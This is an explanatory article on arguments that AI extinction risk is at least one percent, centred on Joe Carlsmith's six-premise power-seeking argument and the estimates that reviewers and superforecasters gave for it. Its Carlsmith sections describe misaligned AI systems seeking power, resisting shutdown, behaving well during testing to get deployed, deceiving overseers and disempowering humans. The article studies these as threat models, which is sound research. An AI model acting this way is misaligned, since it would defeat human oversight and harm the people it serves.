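# Arguments that AI extinction risk is at least about one percent

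## What a one-percent floor claims and how it is calculated

AI extinction risk is the probability that artificial intelligence will cause the death of all humans. Published estimates vary widely, and some are for related outcomes that often go by the same name. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of advanced AI, lists figures from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety). Some writers argue only for a floor, a value that a reasonable estimate should not fall below. They list the steps that would lead to the catastrophe, give each step a modest probability, and multiply the probabilities together. The result is often one percent or a little more.

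A version with four steps shows the arithmetic. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives this century (probability 0.7). Some of these systems acquire dangerous misaligned goals, that is, goals that conflict with what their developers or users intend (0.3). Nobody detects the failure until it is too late (0.3). Humans cannot recover (0.2). Then:

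0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0126, or 1.26 percent

On these numbers each of the last three steps will probably not happen, even if everything before it does, and the product still comes out above one percent. But the result is fragile. Halving every number divides the product by sixteen:

0.35 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0008, or about 0.08 percent

A much smaller disagreement, such as putting misaligned goals at 0.23 instead of 0.3, is also enough to bring the total just under one percent. The total also depends on the number of steps. Four equally likely steps multiply to one percent when each has a probability of about 0.32, while six need about 0.46 each. An author who splits the same story into more steps therefore has to give each step a higher probability to keep the total the same. Failing to do so is part of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

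### Degrees of belief and the chain rule

The 0.7 and the 0.3s are degrees of belief, which express how confident a person is that something will happen. They are not frequencies, because nobody can count how many civilisations have survived the arrival of transformative AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists degrees of belief as one of three main concepts of probability. The other two are the support that evidence lends to a claim and physical chance, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay. The axioms of probability constrain how degrees of belief fit together but leave the starting values almost entirely open, so a person can do the multiplication above correctly and still have no good reason for the 0.3s.

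Starting values can also be unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw example odds for other improbable events gave much lower estimates.

The multiplication itself rests on the definition of conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened:

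P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the probability that A and B both happen. Doing the same for a third event gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

By the chain rule, the probabilities of the steps towards an AI catastrophe can be multiplied even if the steps influence one another, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, the chance that the first card drawn from a shuffled pack is an ace is 4 in 52. If it is, three aces remain among 51 cards, so the chance of drawing two aces is 4/52 × 3/51, about 0.45 percent. The product is exact even though the draws are not independent, because the second fraction already takes the first draw into account. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that their own formula, which multiplies the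 probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the probability that a permanent existential outcome follows, does not assume independence either. They add that the formula does not show that the catastrophe causes the outcome, which requires a separate account.

The objection does hold against a different calculation, one that uses marginal probabilities. A marginal probability is the probability of a step considered alone, with nothing assumed about the others. Take the last step of the example. Asked out of the blue how likely it is that humanity will one day face an AI failure from which it cannot recover, a person might say 0.05, since in most of the futures they imagine there is nothing to recover from. Asked the same thing about a world in which dangerous systems already exist and have gone unnoticed until late, they might say 0.2. Only the 0.2 belongs in the product. Putting 0.05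 there instead gives about 0.3 percent, and the floor has vanished through a slip in bookkeeping that has nothing to do with AI. (Someone who knows only the marginal probabilities can put bounds on the joint probability but cannot calculate it.)

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine how their views would change if the argument's earlier premises turned out true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

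### Best guesses, products of best guesses and floors

A best guess is the probability a person finds most credible for the whole event, all things considered, whether or not they multiplied anything to reach it. A product of best guesses multiplies together the most credible value for each step, while a floor uses a deliberately low value for each step.

Someone whose best guesses for the four steps are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 would put the chance of extinction by this route at their product, 9 percent. To find a floor, they have to ask how low an informed, reasonable person could go on each step. If they settle on 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, their floor is 1.26 percent. A less worried colleague might hold those same four numbers as best guesses. For the colleague, 1.26 percent is an estimate, and a floor would be lower, perhaps as low as the 0.08 percent that came from halving all four numbers.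 The same calculation can support different claims depending on how its author chose the inputs, and authors do not always make this clear.

The product is a floor only if every conditional step gets a low value. If reasonable people could put the chance that humans cannot recover at 0.02, a product that uses 0.2 is not a floor, even if the other three numbers are cautious. Using 0.02 instead lowers the product to 0.13 percent. A critic should therefore look first for a step whose value seems sensible but is not low.

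Leaving out a step has the same effect as giving it a probability of one. The example has no separate step for whether a misaligned system would have the means to do lasting damage. Either "humans cannot recover" includes that condition, in which case the 0.2 has to account for it, or the calculation treats the condition as certain when it might not hold.

Multiplying low inputs gives a floor for only one route to extinction, but other routes can only add to the total, so a sound floor for one is also a sound, though probably loose, floor for the whole. For example, AI could contribute to extinction without any misaligned goals if people used it deliberately as a weapon. In their own model, Sienicki and Sienicki add the probability of an existential outcome that passes through a catastrophe to the probability of one that does not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. Dropping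 the second term assumes that it is zero. Other routes can add a lot to the total. Matthew Adelstein, in *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, puts the probability of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 percent, and that of other uses of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8 percent.

Carlsmith calls his numbers provisional best guesses. He also says that estimates built on his premises are lower bounds, because a catastrophe could occur without all of the premises being true. Both descriptions are right, but the lower bound applies only to his own estimate of the total risk. If he believes each of his numbers, he should believe that the overall risk is at least their product. Someone who starts with lower numbers need not accept that bound, and showing that this person is unreasonable requires an argument about each premise.

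### Endpoints and horizons

Extinction means the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Disempowerment means that humans lose control over their collective future, whether or not they survive. In the four-step example, "humans cannot recover" could mean that everyone is dead or that several billion people live under systems they can no longer overrule. On the second reading, 1.26 percent is the probability of permanent disempowerment, and an extinction estimate needs a fifth factor, the probability that everyone dies given that humans have permanently lost control. If that factor is 0.5, the extinction estimate is 0.63 percent, which is below the one-percent floor.

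The fifth factor is plausibly well below one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are spread across the globe, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and could adapt if present institutions collapsed. A process that could wreck global institutions would still need another way to reach every survivor.

Risk estimates can be attached to the wrong outcome when people repeat them. Respondents to the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave a mean probability of 14.4 percent that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* repeats the 14.4 percent as a figure for extinction, although it also warns that the definition of "doom" varies between estimates. It lists Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, at 46 percent, which is his 2023 estimate of the probability that humanity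 irreversibly ruins its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate was 20 percent for most humans dying in that period, and 11 percent for most humans dying because of an AI takeover. Even the 11 percent is not an estimate of extinction, because "most" meant more than half.

The same survey shows that respondents' estimates do not reliably reflect these distinctions. One group of 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median was 5 percent. A separate group of 661 estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcomes, and the median was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Each respondent saw only one wording, so no individual was inconsistent,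 but the two medians cannot both be good estimates. A third group of 655 answered the first question with "within the next 100 years" added, and their median was also 5 percent.

A time limit should matter more than that. A risk of one percent per decade adds up to almost 7 percent over seven decades. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, many others run to 2100, and some have no end date. Some estimates also assume that transformative AI arrives. In the four-step example, the risk under that assumption is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.8 percent. Including the first step, which allows for the possibility that transformative AI never arrives, lowers the risk to 1.26 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that estimates with different endpoints, horizons or conditioning events cannot be combined directly, and the same caution applies to comparing which is higher.

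### A published formula

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use this kind of calculation in an academic paper. ("P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) The two economists draw a decision tree with four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI emerges within a chosen period T. They use the term strictly, for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans.
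- p₂: given that, the AI takes over decision-making in a way humans cannot reverse, either because people hand it over for efficiency's sake or because the AI seizes it.
- p₃: given a takeover, the AI's goals are misaligned with the long-run flourishing of humankind.
- p₄: given a takeover by an AI that starts out well aligned, the AI is not corrigible, meaning that its goals do not adjust correctly when circumstances change or new information comes in.

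Two paths through the tree end badly. Either the AI is misaligned from the start, or it starts well, goes wrong later and cannot be corrected. The paths exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Suppose, for illustration, that all four probabilities are 0.5. The first path then contributes 12.5 percent and the second 6.25 percent, for a total of about 19 percent. Multiplying all four probabilities together would give 6.25 percent, a third of the correct total, because p₄ belongs to an alternative path and is not a further step on the first. If all four are 0.2, the formula gives 1.4 percent, and if all four are 0.1, it gives about 0.2 percent.

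Growiec and Prettner consider only takeovers, setting aside accidents and deliberate misuse, and note that total existential risk is therefore greater than their analysis covers. But even low values for all four probabilities would not make the formula's output a floor for extinction risk. Both paths treat doom as certain once a takeover has gone wrong, and "doom" in the formula includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, although Growiec and Prettner say in their introduction that people usually take p(doom) to mean the probability of extinction this century. The formula also doesn't limit doom to this century, because T refers only to when the technology arrives, and on the path through p₄ the deaths may come long afterwards.

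They mainly ask how much risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. They imagine a planner who weighs the gains from an aligned takeover against immediate extinction from a misaligned one, and calculate the p₃ at which the planner would be indifferent between having the technology and doing without it. With growth of 30 percent a year after the takeover, a 3 percent discount rate and moderately high risk aversion, this value is about 0.28 percent. If risk aversion is somewhat lower, so that extra consumption always adds appreciably to welfare, it is 45 percent.

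## Carlsmith's six-premise argument

Joe Carlsmith published the best-known calculation of this kind in April 2021, when he was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides an argument that had circulated for years into six premises and gives each a probability. Power helps with almost any goal, he argues, so an AI system that plans well and has the wrong goal has a reason to acquire money, computing power and influence, and to stop people switching it off. This makes it different from a nuclear meltdown, which does great damage but does not resist the people cleaning it up. In a 2023 abridgement, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith compares building such systems to creating a second advanced species, perhaps much more powerful than humans, without knowing whether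 anyone can control it.

### The systems in question

The argument covers only AI systems with three properties. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, meets this condition. A thermostat does not, and neither does a program that writes a business plan on request but has no aim of its own in doing so.
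- Strategic awareness: the model it plans with is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to prevent a shutdown, about as well as a human could. AlphaGo fails here, because its model stops at the edge of the board.

Carlsmith deliberately set the bar lower than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence". A specialised system could meet it, and so could a collection of simpler programs working together. He notes that some systems that qualify would not be very threatening. The low bar makes the first premise easier to satisfy but the later ones harder.

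### The six premises

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, as the chain rule requires.

The first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. Carlsmith puts the probability of this at 65 percent. He relies mainly on his own judgement of where AI progress is heading, but also on expert opinion and other Open Philanthropy forecasts. In one of those forecasts, Ajeya Cotra uses the human brain as a reference point and estimates a more than 65 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. Carlsmith thinks a figure below 10 percent for his premise would be "weirdly confident". AI progress since 2021 has made his 65 percent estimate look low.

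The second premise is that people will have strong incentives to build these systems (80 percent). Running a company or a research programme means choosing actions by predicting their consequences, so a machine that cannot do this can take over only part of the work. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If the cheapest way to make tables is from flammable wood, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones. The remaining 20 percent mainly covers the possibility that narrow tools will do most of the work without planning or strategic awareness. He takes this seriously because people have often wrongly assumed that machines must do a task the way humans do.

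Carlsmith assigns 40 percent to the third premise, alignment difficulty. It holds that building an APS system that does not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets is much harder than building one that does but still looks attractive to deploy. One reason is that developers have to train on imperfect stand-ins for what they want. For example, an AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another reason is that training selects for good behaviour without directly controlling the goal that produces it. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, an AI may learn to look for green arrows instead of the exit. A system with the wrong goal might also behave well during testing in order to be deployed.

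Carlsmith expects that guaranteeing good behaviour in every physically possible situation would be very difficult. He gives the premise a probability of only 40 percent because it covers only situations that arise, and developers can restrict those, limit what a system can do, and train hard against any power-seeking they observe.

The fourth premise is that deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent). To explain why anyone would deploy such systems, Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees engineered to be much cleverer than people. These chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food and entertainment. Scientists might confine them at first, but during a pandemic or a military rivalry somebody would use them more freely, and those who refused would fall behind. He does expect a good number of warning shots,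 harmful or nearly harmful incidents that could prompt people to act before a catastrophe. He doubts that these will be enough, partly because more capable systems can better predict which misbehaviour humans will catch, so the incidents may become rarer while the danger grows.

Carlsmith gives a 40 percent probability to the fifth step, in which the harm grows from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the harm would have to become far greater. The systems would need computing power, money, factories or human helpers, and their opponents would have AI too. Serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or even global bans, and Carlsmith points out that countries have held back from human cloning and, in some cases, nuclear power. Correction could still fail if capabilities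 advance very quickly, or if safe methods are so costly that cautious developers cannot compete. Humans could also be disempowered without a single AI taking over, just as chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run even though no one person rules it.

The last premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives it a 95 percent probability and says he has not thought about it very much. The premise could be false if the AI systems did something valuable with the future, though he sees little reason to count on that.

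| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Value that alone would bring the total down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 12.7% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 15.6% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 7.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 18.5% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive to. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of the 2021 draft, he said he thought such cases made up at most about half the risk.

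### How far the total can move

In the last column of the table, one premise changes and the other five stay the same. The probability of any single premise would have to fall by about four-fifths to bring the total below one percent. Cutting all six by a quarter, a more moderate change, would also be enough. The probabilities would then be roughly 49, 60, 30, 49, 30 and 71 percent, none of which would look extreme in a discussion of the subject.

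The total is most sensitive to the two premises at 40 percent, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Changing either by ten percentage points changes the total by about 1.3 points. The same change to timelines or high-impact failures shifts it by 0.8 points, to incentives by 0.6, and to catastrophe by 0.5. Raising both 40 percent premises to 100 percent would bring the total to 32 percent, compared with 16 percent from raising the other four to 100 percent.

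Carlsmith ran a similar test by assigning deliberately low and then high probabilities to all the premises. In the discussion of the draft, he twice gave the resulting range as 0.1 to 40 percent, though in one version of the report the low end is about 1 percent. His central estimate also varied between about 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He did not publish new numbers for the premises with it. Shorter timelines are probably not the whole explanation, because even certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would raise the product only to 7.9 percent. Raising alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40 to 56 percent each would bring it above 10 percent without any change to the other four premises.

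### What the invited reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the draft, and Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews with a table of the reviewers' probabilities. An economist wrote another review but declined to make it public in that form. The twelve reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers, a software engineer and an academic computer scientist. After reading the draft, they answered a written questionnaire, Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), which allowed short answers and told them that Carlsmith would see their answers by default. A funder of AI safety work chose this small group, so the group's average probability is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. The reviews are more useful for seeing where informed readers disagree with the argument.

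Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent (David Thorstad, a philosopher) to more than 77 percent (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The median was a little under 3 percent, and four of the twelve were below one percent. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher outside this group, assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reported an estimate of 3 percent in the Alignment Newsletter, then said 4 percent would be more accurate because his probability for the fourth premise had been too low.

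The reviewers with low totals disagreed about which premise was weak. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave 10 percent to timelines and 95 percent to high-impact failures, while the software engineer gave them 90 and 10 percent. Both ended up at about 2 percent. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, reached 0.4 percent largely by giving low probabilities to timelines (30 percent) and alignment difficulty (15 percent), since he found it plausible that developers could select against power-seeking during training.

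As a result, combining the typical answers to each premise gives a misleading picture of the typical reviewer's overall estimate. Ten of the twelve reviewers gave separate, unambiguous answers to the first five premises. The medians of those answers multiply to almost 10 percent, more than three times the same ten reviewers' median overall estimate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose estimate was 0.5 percent, thought that people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless AI advanced very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception. He gave China as an example of a very capable agent that already exists, probably seeks power, and has values he considers bad, and he pointed out that competition usually keeps such agents in check. The comparison is a fair challenge to the fifth premise, but it holds only if the competitors are on the humans' side. Carlsmith is partly worried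 about a world in which nearly all the most capable systems are misaligned and also drive most economic and scientific growth. Competition among those systems would not obviously leave humans with any power.

Thorstad's total is so low because he gave alignment difficulty 0.1 percent and disempowerment 0.5 percent. In his review, he asked for a positive argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power is useful for most of them. Thorstad (2026) develops this objection at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that the case for catastrophe needs a strong form of the thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Carlsmith himself lists this part of the argument among the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead. If Thorstad is right, nobody should be confident that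 misaligned systems will seek power on a dangerous scale. But that isn't enough to justify 99.9 percent confidence that the third premise is false, because a thesis can be true even if nobody has defended it well.

### What the superforecasters thought

The second exercise used superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy supported it through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (October 2023) explains that the participants answered nearly the same questionnaire as the invited reviewers, plus a question about whether splitting the problem into stages had biased their overall estimates.

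Twenty-one superforecasters answered the questions individually in September 2022. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. Fifteen of the 21 gave an overall probability below one percent, five gave between 5 and 15 percent, and one answered "20% or around 0%". Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined and participants could challenge each other and revise their forecasts. The final figures, from May 2023, are the medians of all participants' last forecasts.

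| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Invited reviewers (median of ten) | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 64% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 57% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% (nine answers) | 76.5% | 40% |
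| The six numbers multiplied | 5.1% | 9.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 2.75% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which are that APS systems are feasible, that people have strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Their final medians imply a 42 percent chance that all three hold, while Carlsmith's numbers imply 21 percent. The superforecasters were much less worried about the last three premises. Multiplying those gives 0.5 percent for the superforecasters and about 25 percent for Carlsmith, roughly a fiftyfold difference. The invited reviewers were close to Carlsmith on high-impact failures and catastrophe, and more worried than he was about disempowerment (57 percent compared with his 40).

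The superforecasters and Carlsmith differ most on the disempowerment premise. If the superforecasters had given it Carlsmith's 40 percent instead of 5 percent, the product of their six estimates would have risen from 0.2 to 1.7 percent. Using his number for any other single premise would leave the product at about half a percent or less. The main disagreement is therefore about whether humanity could contain AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage, and the superforecasters' median answer is that it almost certainly could.

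The forecasters also differ from Carlsmith on the last premise, where their median is 40 percent. Carlsmith regards this premise as largely a question of ethics and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. That is reasonable, since a good record at predicting elections and wars is not much evidence of good judgement about which futures are worth having. But setting aside their answer on this premise would not raise the estimate to one percent, because their probabilities for the first five premises multiply to only 0.5 percent.

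The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1 percent, five times the 0.2 percent obtained by multiplying their medians for the separate premises. These figures need not match, since different people can have the median answer on different questions. But some individuals also gave answers that were hard to reconcile. In the first round, one AI expert gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.4 percent but an overall estimate of 15 percent. Choosing between 0.2 and 1 percent therefore depends on whether the superforecasters thought more clearly about the separate premises or the overall risk, which cannot be determined from these figures alone.

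A longer horizon raises their estimate. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. If it does arrive by then, they gave a 6 percent chance that loss of control over it leads to extinction or drastically curtails humanity's future by 2200. Multiplied, these come to 2.4 percent, against their 1 percent for power-seeking AI by 2070. (General intelligence is a different threshold from APS systems, which is how the 40 percent can sit beside their 80 percent for timelines, though Carlsmith wonders whether the definitions really justify so large a gap.)

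Carlsmith lowered his confidence in his own view only slightly after seeing the results. He had not found the forecasters' written arguments persuasive, he was unsure how far their skill extends to questions about the distant future, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates than his.

### Whether the report supports a floor

The report does not establish a one-percent floor, because Carlsmith's total falls to 0.1 percent when he uses low values throughout. He did not write it to establish a floor either. In the discussion of the draft, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that writers on AI risk tend to publish the low end of what they believe because it is easier to defend, so readers anchor on numbers the writers think are too small. Carlsmith replied that he had tried to give his best guess, without lowering it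 to avoid sounding alarmist or raising it to be cautious.

The reviews also make it harder to treat one percent as a minimum. After reading the same arguments, a third of the published reviewers and most of the superforecasters who worked alone gave estimates below it. They could all be wrong. Thorstad's 0.1 percent for alignment difficulty is hard to defend, and Wallace's 10 percent for timelines had also become hard to defend by 2026. But a person can arrive at a total below one percent without giving any single premise such a low probability. Aschenbrenner's lowest was 20 percent. To show that his total is unreasonable, a critic would have to show that several moderate estimates are each too low.

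Extinction is also a different outcome from the one Carlsmith estimated. His first five premises give a 5.4 percent chance that humans permanently lose power by 2070. An extinction estimate would replace the sixth premise with the probability that everyone dies, given that loss of power. The result is above one percent only if that probability is more than about 18.5 percent, or about 10 percent on his revised total. Carlsmith does not estimate this probability. He mentions biological weapons, attacks on food and water supplies and outright extinction as ways for AI systems to disempower people, but he also says the systems might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. On the superforecasters' medians, the chance of extinction by this route would be about half a percent even if disempowerment were certain to kill everyone.

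## Nanda's and Chappell's arguments that a one-percent risk is enough

Carlsmith was trying to give a best guess, while other writers argue that even a minimum estimate is high enough to act on. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022), the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda starts from at least a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction in his lifetime and at least a 0.1 percent chance that a biological catastrophe does. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and "x-risk" is existential risk.) Nanda wrote for people who introduce newcomers to the movement. He thought they spent too much time on contested moral philosophy, when either number would be reason enough for someone to consider working on the problem.

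### Nanda's steps

Nanda offers his case as a way to open a conversation. It has roughly four steps, and he does not give each one a probability.

Machines can become at least as intelligent as people. The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, and evolution produced it under constraints that engineers do not face, such as a tight energy budget and the width of the birth canal. Nanda sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

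He thought this could happen within his lifetime. He saw a good chance that language models would reach human level and beyond as developers made them larger. Even if deep learning turned out to be a fad, the field of AI was less than 70 years old and had changed paradigms every 10 to 30 years, so he could expect another one in his lifetime.

Nanda argues that some of these systems would have an incentive to compete with humanity for power. Nanda relies on the three properties in Carlsmith's report and adds that developers find it notoriously hard to specify the right objective.

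The systems succeed, and everyone dies. Nanda compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, which survive mainly because humans want them to.

He says it is far from obvious that the argument holds, but he finds it plausible enough to put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or more. His best guess is 10 to 20 percent. The 1 percent is a judgement about the whole argument, set at between a tenth and a twentieth of his best guess. That leaves a wide margin for error, though only for readers who share that guess. If the probabilities of four steps multiply to 20 percent, halving each of them still leaves 1.25 percent, but if they multiply to 10 percent, halving each leaves only about 0.6 percent.

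The last step has the least support. Nanda points out that extinction means killing even Australian farmers, submarine crews, and people in bunkers and in space. He thinks there is a much stronger case for a catastrophe that kills almost everyone or brings down civilisation, perhaps temporarily. He would want to prevent either, so the difference matters little to him, but it matters for a minimum estimate of extinction risk. Even if he overstated the probability of the last step fivefold, his best guess would still imply a 2 to 4 percent risk of extinction.

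### Why one percent would be enough

Many arguments for reducing existential risk depend on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. Nanda does not identify as a longtermist and gives people alive now more weight than people in the distant future, but he thinks this makes almost no difference to what he should do. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. He adds that people don't need a formal theory of expected value to see why such a risk matters, since they already insist that bridges and planes have failure rates far below 0.1 percent.

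Some longtermist arguments multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss. If extinction would prevent 10²⁰ future lives, a one-in-ten-billion chance of it means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than are alive today. If only the present 8 billion people count, the expected loss is less than one life. Replying to readers of his post, Nanda said he was much more sceptical of arguments that use probabilities this small, and that his own argument needed only a risk of 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

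One of those readers was not persuaded by the phrase "even if there's a 1% chance", having seen many estimates that were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. The reader later accepted that someone who is fairly confident the chance is at least 1 percent has a good reason to act, but objected to people who say "1 percent" when they mean only that they cannot rule something out. Nanda's argument therefore depends on whether his four steps justify the number.

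Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case about public spending. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would have governments impose extreme costs on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not have this problem. They estimate that an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. (Applying their method to AI alone gives about 0.6 percent.)

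The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out what a 1 percent risk would be worth avoiding. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In his model, if s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

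s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption and is about 180 for an average American. If effectiveness is set deliberately low, at 0.01, and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, and s is about the same.

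His fuller model gives larger numbers. At baseline, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years if the risk is 1 percent, and 8.3 percent if it is 0.5 percent. These results give no weight to future generations. But Jones also finds that when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount can be zero.

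Counting only people now alive can also favour developing superintelligence sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die without medical advances that such AI might bring, and in his models it is often worth accepting even a high probability of catastrophe to get them. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only people now alive.

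A reader of Nanda's post made the same point with numbers. Suppose a ten-year pause in AI development cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. That saves about 80 million people in expectation. But about 680 million people will die of all causes in those ten years, and if AI-enabled medicine could have saved all of them, the pause would cause far more deaths than it prevents. It is extreme to assume that AI would prevent every death from the start of those ten years, but even if it saved only a tenth of those people, the loss would nearly cancel the gain. Nanda agreed that his argument did not justify a long pause for so small a reduction in risk, but replied that most of what he wanted, such as safety research, better testing and some regulation, involved much less of a trade-off.

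### Chappell's premises

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell addresses colleagues who confidently dismiss AI risk. He could not tell whether they thought the risk was negligible or thought people should ignore even a non-negligible risk. He sets out four premises and asks which one they reject.

- Humanity will develop superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, sooner or later. Nothing in principle prevents it, and nobody should assume that politics or society will. Nor can anyone be confident that it is more than a decade away. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years.
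- The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
- Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humans could gradually lose control of their future.
- Society should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. A 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might well not survive is enough to count as one.

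He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures, and leaves open what those measures should be.

The 1 percent in this argument is the probability that superintelligence arrives. The probability of extinction is lower, because it also depends on what happens next. If extinction would then have a 10 percent chance, the risk over the decade is:

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

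A 1 percent chance of superintelligence implies a 1 percent chance of extinction only if superintelligence would certainly cause extinction. The claim that "we can't be confident that humanity would long survive" is far weaker, so a person could accept every premise and still put the risk of extinction well below 1 percent. The argument supports precaution but does not show that the risk is at least 1 percent.

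In his earlier *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell suggests that society should put some resources into reducing global catastrophic risks unless people can be confident that the probability of disaster is below something like one in a million. Even a 0.1 percent risk is a thousand times that threshold.

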